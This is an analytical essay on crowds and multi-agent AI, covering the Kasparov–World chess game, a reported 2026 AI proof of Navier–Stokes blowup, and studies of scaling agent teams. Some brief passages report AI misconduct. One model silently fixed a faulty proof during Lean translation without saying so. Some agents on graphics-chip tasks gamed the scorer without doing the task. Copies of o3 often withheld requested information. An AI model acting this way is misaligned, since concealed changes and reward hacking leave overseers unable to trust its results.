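According to TarjeiJS, Carlsen thought the World had played "very, very sound chess" without looking for the most enterprising moves. Avoiding mistakes was enough for a draw, so the game is better evidence that an organised crowd can be reliable than that it can be original. It is also only one game. Even if Carlsen would win 80 percent of games against this crowd and draw the rest, he would have had a 20 percent chance of drawing this one.

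Results against other crowds have varied. Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, beat nearly 70,000 players in 2024, and Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. Carlsen also drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11.

### Help from computers

By 2025, chess programs were far stronger than any human, so a crowd that copied their moves could easily have drawn against Carlsen. Chess.com's rules forbade this, but no website can monitor what 143,000 people do on their other devices. Most players probably obeyed, since no good program would have recommended the bishop move that 35 percent of them chose. But just a few cheats could have influenced a close vote through the comments. Comparing the World's moves with those a program ranks first would be a partial check, although strong players often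 choose the same moves without help.

In 1999 players on both sides used programs openly. The programs helped the World prepare for complicated middlegame positions, but their advice was almost worthless in the queen endgame that decided the game. At the World's request, Nalimov, Wirth and Haworth supplied endgame tables for positions with two queens on each side, which they describe in *KQQKQQ and the Kasparov-World Game* (1999), but the game never reached such a position. Kasparov's program found the forced checkmate he announced at the end. The programs of 1999 were much weaker than today's, so they probably contributed less to the World's success than undetected use of programs could have in 2025.

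### Whether the crowd was necessary

Nielsen concludes from the 1999 game that large groups can solve creative problems "well beyond the reach of any of them alone". A chess player who commented on his essay disagreed, crediting Krush and Khalifman and arguing that the thousands of others mattered only because they followed good advice. He guessed that, at one move a day, two ordinary grandmasters working together would be about equal to Kasparov, and he would bet on three to beat him.

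He also argued that slow games reduce an expert's advantage, because weaker players can consult books and move pieces around on a real board. He had trouble in correspondence games against people he could beat blindfolded at normal speed. The World might have done much worse against Kasparov with only a few minutes per move.

Some of the World's members were also exceptional players. Khalifman won the international chess federation's world championship during the game, although Kasparov didn't play in that championship. Kasparov also sometimes consulted two other strong players and read the World's forum to see what the team was planning. The game was therefore closer to a contest between two teams than its title suggests.

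The World would probably have played about as well without most of the 50,000 voters, as long as Krush and the other analysts still chose the moves. Without Krush, it would probably have played worse. The other three coaches all recommended the same alternative to Khalifman's move 18, and none took much interest in the forum. Krush probably made more difference to the game than many stronger players did, even though she also recommended the move that lost it. Someone else might have organised the analysis, but that person would also have needed the voters' trust.

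The open invitation still gave the World an advantage that a small team of grandmasters would have lacked. A larger crowd is more likely to include someone with the right idea, such as Yasha, whom nobody would have known to recruit. It is also more likely to include a player as strong as Khalifman.

Parallel copies of an AI model lack part of this advantage, because they are all equally able. They might be much easier to organise than strangers on a forum, and could examine different branches of an analysis tree without getting tired or arguing over credit. They would still need a way to recognise the best result. The exhaustive computer analysis that could do this for the World's last moves was not ready until November, a month after the game ended.

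## Ten thousand AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed that a team of about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics should suit a large crowd better than chess suited the World team in 1999, because a computer can check a finished proof.

### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

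$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = f - \nabla p + \Delta u, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure and $f$ is any outside force, such as a propeller. The term $\Delta u$ represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed, and the second equation means the fluid is incompressible. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is *blowup*, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this because they consist of molecules, so the problem is about the equations.

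A fluid's limited energy does not rule out blowup. If a vortex shrinks to a tenth of its width in every direction while its speed rises tenfold, the energy per unit of volume rises a hundredfold and the volume falls a thousandfold. The total energy falls to a tenth, so the vortex could keep shrinking and speeding up without running out of energy. Viscosity might stop it, but nobody could prove that it always would.

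Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the question on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved, so it was natural to think that the other six needed someone of his ability.

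The Navier–Stokes problem had become more approachable, however. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes the Spanish mathematician Diego Córdoba as saying that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes blowup. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup inside a cylinder for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, then developed a way to build blowups by hand from an infinite series of ever finer layers. By 2023 he and Córdoba had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but it needed an outside force that was not smooth.

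The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them would solve it. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, for a fluid that starts at rest. Even if the proof is right, a fluid with no outside force might still always stay smooth.

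The smoothness of the force is what makes C difficult. Anyone can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but that force will normally become infinite too. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how the claimed proof avoids this. It begins with a collapsing vortex that almost satisfies the equations but leaves a mismatch that grows without limit. Small, rapid ripples are then added to the flow. Their velocities average out, but the momentum they carry does not, and it cancels most of the mismatch. Each correction leaves a smaller error, and after endlessly many corrections the remainder is smooth enough to serve as the outside force. If the blowup happens at time 1, the top speed grows at least in proportion to

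$$(1-t)^{-(1+\delta)/2},$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number below 1/200. This lower limit rises about tenfold whenever the remaining time shrinks by a factor of a hundred.

### How the agents worked

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, when the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had started training a new internal model four days earlier. OpenAI describes this model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model. The researchers used the new model to run agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

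The researchers gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others. They also set some easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and produced a claimed proof that needed no outside force. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.

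The groups tried different approaches. The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the rest. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. A group of around 10,000 agents reached the claimed proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and verifying the result.

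The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. If every agent had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined working time would be about 100 years, though many presumably started later.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million.

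### What others have checked

A proof that passes Lean's checks contains no faulty steps. But people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean correctly expresses the Navier–Stokes problem, and a Lean proof shows that a written proof is correct only if the two make the same argument.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's paper and its code don't match. For one estimate, OpenAI's paper needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the code needs five, so the code proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument.

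They also show how this can happen with a simpler example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model corrected the error without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. If OpenAI's written proof contained a mistake, the same thing could have happened.

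Bastounis and his coauthors do not claim that it contains one, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal and reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

People have also started to work through the written argument. Lei and Ren, at Fudan University in Shanghai, have rewritten it in two papers, the second more than 100 pages long. They changed some of the steps and reached the same result. This is encouraging, but the papers explain the proof and are not a referee's report. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) uses OpenAI's solution to construct many more blowups, but it assumes that the solution is right and so doesn't test it.

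Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that he was thrilled it had been solved. The European Mathematical Society was more cautious in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), which called the announcement a milestone partly because a major problem "may finally have been resolved".

The Clay Mathematics Institute can't settle the matter before late 2028, because its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet at least two years before the institute will consider it. The solution must also have won general acceptance among mathematicians, according to the online encyclopaedia MathWorld. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

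The claim came sooner than most specialists had expected. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about the Millennium problems. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. An early success is consistent with that forecast, but anyone who thought one likely in 2026 would almost certainly have given a higher chance for 2040.

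### People, model and number

OpenAI's researchers made several decisions that may have been essential. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and moved the agents to it. They also decided when the groups should share their insights, although Codex sorted the insights. Any of these decisions might have saved the agents weeks of work in the wrong direction or made little difference. A separate test is needed to find out whether agents can make such choices themselves.

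Quanta reports that the agents also relied heavily on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. Lei and Ren describe a looser connection. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers each amplify the next, whereas OpenAI's ripples repair a vortex that is already collapsing. Using small oscillations to supply a missing force also has a long history in other work on fluids. Either way, the agents combined and extended ideas that people had published, much as Muthukrishna would expect.

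The improvement in the model plausibly contributed to the success. OpenAI launched the effort partly because the new model had done much better than its predecessors on tests, and about 100 agents were enough for the Euler result. But OpenAI doesn't report giving Navier–Stokes to 10,000 agents running on an older model, so nobody can say how much the improvement contributed.

The effect of the number of agents is the hardest part to assess. The futurist Ramez Naam points out that we know how many AI researchers OpenAI ran, but not what the additional ones contributed. OpenAI reports no attempt in which one agent, or a hundred, received the same instructions and the same total amount of computing. The successful group was very large, but it also had the Euler result, a better version of the model and ideas from the other groups. Tests on easier problems can separate these factors. *Avalon-M1*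 (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared teams with single agents using the same model, and found that giving one agent as many tokens as a team recovered about four-fifths of the team's advantage.

The large number of agents may have helped, because the groups could explore many approaches at once, and a failed approach did no harm if another succeeded. But Lean could only check an argument once somebody had written it out in full. It couldn't be used to determine whether a half-finished idea was worth pursuing, so Codex and the researchers had to choose among partial results, much as Irina Krush chose among the forum's suggestions.

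Another of OpenAI's claims suggests that having many workers helps most when a promising approach already exists but takes a lot of work to complete. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium problem about the equations behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The proof builds on a very complicated programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, saw no obvious obstacle in that programme and told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

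If Witten is right, the first half of the problem needed more people of Balaban's ability, and parallel copies of a sufficiently able model could meet that need. Witten expects the second half, known as the mass gap, to take much longer because nobody has left a comparable route to follow, so even ten people of Balaban's ability might not have helped with it.

### How long the world would have waited

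OpenAI's effort began with an inaccurate rumour about the work of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic. By 22 August they had used AI models to produce a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They believed they also had a proof of blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but they had not finished verifying it.

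According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI's researchers acted after hearing about the pair's method and finished the job with a single prompt. OpenAI describes a much longer process. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The rumour may have mattered more than any data, because people are more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem when they think somebody has just shown that it can be solved.

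Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that blowup can happen with no outside force. If correct, the result is stronger than OpenAI's, because it would also show that version A is false. When the article appeared, nobody outside the team had reported checking the paper, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical calculation the proof depends on.

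The paper came 73 days after OpenAI's announcement. By then the researchers could have read OpenAI's proof, so the gap doesn't measure how long they would have taken alone. But they were already close to a proof in August, and without OpenAI's run, one would probably have come months later, or perhaps a year or two later.

Their progress depended on AI as well. Estimating AI's overall contribution therefore requires a comparison with a field that had no such models. In that case, the people most likely to have reached the result instead are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They had been stuck on making the force smooth, and might have needed a few more years or much longer. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to do it themselves.

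### Successes without a list of failures

A single success doesn't show how often a system succeeds. OpenAI's agents started on all six open Millennium problems and a few others, and the company reported results on Navier–Stokes and Euler. Counting the other five Millennium problems as failures would be unfair, because the researchers took agents off them after a few days.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 open problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a better basis for comparison because it separates what a system solves under a fixed budget from what systems have solved over all attempts. Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in one attempt. It would solve one or two of the 68 with one attempt at each, and about 59 with a hundred independent attempts at each. Someone who saw only the larger total might think the system could solve most open problems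 on request, when it needed a great deal of luck and money.

OpenAI's other announcements also lack this information. In October it published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The release doesn't show how many problems the model attempted, or how many of the results other mathematicians will want to use. According to Hindustan Times, speakers at a Royal Society meeting later that month complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people can barely read.

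### What an olympiad score predicts

Before AI systems were proving new theorems, people often judged them by the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems and a maximum score of 42 points. A human contestant's score is a good predictor of later research output. In "Invisible Geniuses" (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed the careers of about 4,700 contestants. Each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.5 percent more citations. Gold medallists were also fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten best departments to win a Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics.

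A contestant's country mattered too. Contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent less than contestants with the same score from high-income countries, and received 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaulé conclude that the world loses a good deal of mathematics because talented people never get to do research.

An AI system with a perfect score might not follow the same pattern. A teenager who scores 42 usually also has the curiosity and persistence that research requires, which is partly why the score predicts later work. A model might reach 42 by training on enormous numbers of similar problems and have neither quality. Olympiad problems also have solutions that a student can find in a few hours, whereas a research problem may take years or turn out to be the wrong one to work on. Every copy of the model would get the same score for the same reasons, so a thousand perfect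 scores from one model would predict no more than a single one.

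## Experiments that add copies of the same AI model

To find out what extra agents contribute, researchers have to give the same model the same task and change only the number of copies. OpenAI didn't report such a comparison for its Navier–Stokes run, but several groups published one for smaller problems in 2026. Their results depend heavily on what else stays fixed. If every team gets six hours, a hundred agents use about a hundred times as much computing as one, whereas with a fixed amount of money per team, each of the hundred can do only a hundredth as much as a single agent would.

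### Up to 1,024 agents in six hours

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, run at Microsoft Research. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had six hours to rebuild existing software from scratch, without internet access. The researchers chose the five hardest of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. These included rebuilding FFmpeg, which processes video and sound, and pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The original programs have between 100,000 and 2.8 million lines of code. The score was the share of tests that the rebuilt program passed.

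| Agents | Tests passed, mean of five tasks | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | |
| 32 | 26.52% | |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | | 55.06% |

Using 128 times as many agents led to about 50% more tests passed. On pandoc, going from 128 agents to 1,024 added another four percentage points. The largest team did a total of 256 days of work in six hours, and nobody knows how well a single agent would have done in 256 days.

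The time a team takes to reach a given score is a better measure of the pace of progress in the formula $N^{\lambda}$ than these percentages are, because the tests that remain tend to be harder and no team can pass more than 100 percent. On pandoc, 8 agents first passed 30 percent of the tests at the 90-minute checkpoint, and 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. This is a rough figure from one task, but it is well below 1. Ramez Naam has used data of this kind to argue against forecasts that expect large gains from extra copies.

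The teams had no manager. Each agent read what the others had done, announced what it would work on, wrote and tested the code, and merged it into the shared codebase. Every agent received the same instructions, but the larger teams developed more elaborate ways of working. In a team of 32, several agents approved a contribution to PHP, then withdrew their approval until its author fixed a failure that another agent had found. In the team of 1,024, some agents specialised in combining other agents' code.

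Rebuilding software suits a large team unusually well. A program like pandoc has many parts that agents can write separately, and the tests show whether each part works.

### When more copies lower the score

Many tasks don't divide so easily. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes Google's tests of 180 agent configurations, which varied in model, task and organisation. On financial analysis, agents with a coordinator did 80.9 percent better than a single agent, because they could study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Kim and Liu think communication between agents broke up the reasoning and left too little effort for the task itself.

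Google's researchers also measured how far one agent's mistakes spread into the final result. Agents that worked separately and never checked one another amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator.

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions in turn for three rounds, after which one copy gave the answer. With larger models, accuracy typically rose and then fell as copies were added. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on logical reasoning was about 27 percentage points lower with eight copies than with one. Accuracy also fell when Li and colleagues used filler text to keep the conversation's length constant, so the longer conversation alone does not explain the fall.

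Some of these differences are too small to trust. Each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times each, so the fall of 27 points is about 14 answers out of 51. In the filler test, going from four copies to eight lowered the abstract algebra score by four answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long discussions better.

One large team can also do worse than several small ones. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used teams of copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. The copies in each team worked on the same problem for 12 hours and shared their findings on a message board. On all four tasks given to a team of 100, that team scored lower than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30 percent.

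Agents tended to copy their team's best solution, which helped teams of ten but made teams of a hundred converge too soon. The message board may also have contributed, because in the largest teams its index showed each agent only the newest 100 posts and any older ones it had not yet read. Zhan and colleagues' 1,024 agents avoided much of this problem because they were writing different parts of a program, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents were all trying to improve the same solution.

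A similar difference may explain why managers helped in one study and hurt in the other. When Wang and colleagues replaced the message board with a manager who assigned all the work, teams of ten did worse than independent agents on the three tasks they compared. A manager can divide up a financial analysis, but is less useful when all the agents are working on the same thing and have to wait for instructions.

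Copies may also fail to help one another. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simple game. Each copy needed four pieces of information to complete a task, and other copies held most of them. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and every copy had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79 percent as many tasks as a program that always cooperated. Copies of OpenAI's o3-mini managed 50 percent, and copies of o3, a more capable model, only 17 percent.

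When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 percent, so its copies could play the game but often didn't send what others asked for. This suggests that cooperation is partly a separate ability, which developers may have to train. A small payment for sharing improved the results of the models that withheld information. Yadav and colleagues always used ten copies, so the result doesn't show that larger teams cooperate less.

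### Copies that make the same mistakes

Even copies that cooperate perfectly may add little if they make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ copies each estimate the same quantity, and the variance of each copy's error is $\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/n$. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

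The *effective number* of copies is how many independent ones would give an equally accurate average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Survey statisticians use this formula because neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a hundred people from one street are less informative than a hundred from all over the country. The effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, however large $n$ becomes.

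| Copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and a million would add hardly anything more. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would raise the limit from about ten to about a hundred.

The formula applies to averaging and, roughly, to voting, but not to agents that divide a task into parts, as they did in rebuilding pandoc. It also understates the benefit of many attempts when a verifier can pick out the one that succeeds, although shared mistakes still limit that benefit. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem in one tenth of a field and no chance of solving the rest. A single copy solves 1 percent of all the problems, and a hundred copies solve almost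 exactly 10 percent. A million copies still solve only 10 percent, because they all lack what the other problems require.

In practice, the correlation may change as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assume that it equals $cN^{-\beta}$ for a team of $N$ copies. The effective number is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+c\,(N-1)\,N^{-\beta}}.$$

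The law is named after Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that each person pulls less hard on a rope as the group gets bigger. The number $c$ sets the level of correlation, and β (beta) determines how quickly the correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation never falls and the effective number levels off at $1/c$. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the number of copies.

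Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 copies, mostly of small models, on multiple-choice questions and maths problems. When copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated hard multiple-choice questions, β was 0 and $c$ was 0.85, so the effective number of copies was limited to about 1.2, and 30 copies gave hardly more variety than one. On maths problems, where wrong answers can differ in many more ways, 30 copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's had an effective number of about 6. When the copies read one another's answers, the effective number stayed below 2. If the law holds for much larger teams, a thousand copies working separately would have an effective number of about 16.

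Debate improved accuracy on the maths problems from about 10 percent to 26 percent, but copies that reconsidered their own answers alone reached 28 percent. As a placebo, Bertalanič and Fortuna showed copies answers to unrelated questions, and the effective number grew almost exactly as it did when copies reconsidered alone. Most of the benefit of debate therefore seems to have come from reconsidering. More rounds of debate didn't raise the limit either. Copies that saw one other copy's answers over six rounds came to agree about as much as copies that saw two others' answers over three.

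Mixing models from different families raised the limit. Teams that combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had a limit of 1.9 instead of 1.2 on the hard multiple-choice questions, and 2.9 instead of 1.8 on the maths problems. The improvement was small, since the models have probably learned from much of the same text.

A low effective number can accompany high accuracy, because copies that all answer correctly also agree. A team of perfect copies would have an effective number of one on every question. For the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, the effective number had a limit of about one on questions that the model answered correctly 87 percent of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether copies tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, and again found that the effective number levelled off. But exam questions leave little room for variety, and research might leave much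 more.

### People with different strengths

Copies of a model are also alike in what they do badly. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use an economic model to explain why a group of people can beat an AI system that is more capable than any of them. In their example, a company needs both coding and writing, and its weaker skill holds it back. Its competence $L$ is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills, $\bar y_1$ in coding and $\bar y_2$ in writing:

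$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar y_1 + 1/\bar y_2}.$$

A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 in both skills, so their competence is 5. Now suppose an AI system scores 12 at coding and 2 at writing. It is better than the coder at everything and has a higher competence than either person alone, but it still loses to the pair:

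| Team | Average coding | Average writing | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder or writer alone | 9 or 1 | 1 or 9 | 1.8 |
| Any number of AI copies | 12 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Coder and writer | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| One AI copy and the writer | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Adding copies doesn't help because every copy is bad at writing. The AI system would contribute most by replacing the coder.

This advantage depends on the size of the gap. If the AI system scored 6 in both skills, its copies would beat the pair. The example also includes only one kind of AI, but a developer could train one model mainly for coding and another for writing. Giving copies of the same model different roles seems to help less. Li and colleagues gave each copy its own personality, beliefs and expertise, and accuracy still rose and then fell.

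Imas and colleagues treat coordination as a separate ability, which determines how large a company can usefully become. If workers' average coordination is $y_*$, the company produces most per worker at a size of

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y_*} - 1.$$

At a coordination of 0.75, the best company size is 6, and at 0.9 it is about 16. Above 1, a larger company always produces more per worker. AI systems might eventually exceed 1, since copies can share everything they have worked out and need not have private ambitions. The formula is an assumption, but it fits the experiments in which a team of 100 did worse than smaller teams. It would also explain how a model as capable as o3 could work so poorly in a team.

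### Small-model teams against a frontier model

Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring how many copies of a weaker model it takes to match a stronger one. Besides comparing teams of different sizes, they asked whether many copies of the small Qwen model could beat a few copies of GPT-5.6-sol for the same money. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. GPT-5.6-sol was not OpenAI's best model at the time, since GPT-6 Astra was already available.

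All the tasks had automatic scoring. On most of them, agents could submit their work repeatedly during the run, see the score and try again, and only the best result counted. At the price of five frontier agents, the small-model teams came out ahead on four of eight tasks. Wang and colleagues give full figures for three of these:

| Task | Small-model agents | Their best score | Best of five frontier agents | Small agents per frontier agent |
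|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping underground rock from gravity data | 40 | 29.0 | 19.7 | 8 |
| Classifying points in a network | 30 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 6 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 80 | 52.0 | 47.9 | 16 |

The fourth was designing a rule for choosing which data to label. On these tasks, between 6 and 16 small-model agents were enough to match one frontier agent, and perhaps fewer would have been, since the teams outperformed it.

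The frontier model won on the other four tasks: finding the source of groundwater pollution, placing advertisements on a grid, spreading a language model's work across chips, and writing a fast program for a graphics chip. Its lead was tiny on the chip-balancing task, but on the graphics program one frontier agent scored 20.2, while the best of ten small-model teams scored about 16.5. The small model matched or beat GPT-5.6-sol on six tasks when Wang and colleagues charged for it by the amount of text it processed instead of by computer time.

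The small teams benefited from being erratic. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ attempts will on average score

$$\mu + a_m\sigma,$$

where $a_m$ is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred. Ten times as many attempts therefore add only about one standard deviation, but that is worth a lot if the results vary widely. GPT-5.6-sol had a high average and usually got similar scores, so extra attempts added little. On the formal proof, the average small-model team scored 23.2, but the best of ten scored 54.8.

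The formula also explains why several small teams can do better than either 100 separate agents or one team of 100. Separate agents provide 100 attempts but have a low average result, while one team of 100 provides only one attempt. Ten teams of ten have a higher average than separate agents and still provide ten attempts. They beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and by 27 percent on average across all 12.

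Without a verifier, much of this advantage would disappear. A small-model team chosen at random would score an average of 23.2 on the formal proof, less than half the score of the best of eight teams. On the network task it would average 79.0, compared with 83.0 for a single frontier agent. Even these averages overstate performance without a verifier, because the agents used the scorer throughout their work to decide which ideas to keep.

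Making many attempts could be harmful if the verifier is unreliable. On two of the graphics-chip tasks, some agents found a way to get a high score without doing what the task required, and Wang and colleagues excluded those runs. The more attempts a laboratory makes, the more likely it is that an agent will cheat in this way, and choosing the highest score would then select the cheat. In research, there is often no score until someone has run an expensive experiment or other scientists have examined the result. An exchange rate of 6 to 16 may be about right for some problems in programming and formal mathematics, but there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

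### Faster work or harder problems

If a team of copies gets a better score than a single agent in the same time, the extra copies may only have saved time. In that case, the single agent would eventually have reached the same result. But some problems may be beyond a single agent no matter how long it works.

The experiments with Avalon-M1 show mostly a gain in speed. A single agent that used as many tokens as the team recovered most of the team's advantage, but Zarov and colleagues calculate that the team would reach similar scores in about a third of the time. They had trained Avalon-M1 to work in organisations. When they put two models without that training into the same kind of organisation, each did worse on 12 of 16 tests.

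On some of Wang and colleagues' tasks, adding agents helped more than giving a single agent more time. A single agent averaged 52.0 on the network task after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while a team of ten averaged 79.0. Two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 81.5. On one graphics-chip task, an average team of ten also beat the best of 100 separate agents. In these cases, sharing discoveries let the agents reach results they hadn't reached alone.

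An agent that has stopped improving may not have reached the limit of its ability. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same budget to one agent, four separate agents and a team of four. Four separate agents beat one on three of four tasks, by 10 to 21 percent, but progress slowed in every arrangement as the agents accumulated failed attempts and made ever smaller changes. The researchers then took agents that had stalled on a programming contest and either let them continue or erased everything except their best solution. A single agent improved by 1.6 percent if it continued and by 4.5 percent if it started afresh. For the team, the figures were 1.4 and 9.2 percent, and starting afresh cost much less. Erasing the history clearly helped, but with only three runs of each, the difference between the team and the single agent could be luck.

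Part of the apparent benefit of adding copies may therefore come from starting fresh, which a single agent could also do. If so, the experiments overstate how much extra copies contribute, because they compare them with single agents that never start fresh.

A better model can make a much larger difference than extra copies. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a computer-security problem scored from 0 to 16, the best of 100 separate Qwen agents reached 6. Organising 100 agents into ten teams raised the best score to 7. Separate agents using a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 16. This is only one task, and larger numbers of Qwen agents might have scored a little higher.

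Researchers at the leading companies may see something similar. According to Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown of OpenAI estimated in an interview that less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs by the most advanced systems came from coordination between agents, rather than from what a single agent can do on a long task.

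## AI agents that choose their own research questions

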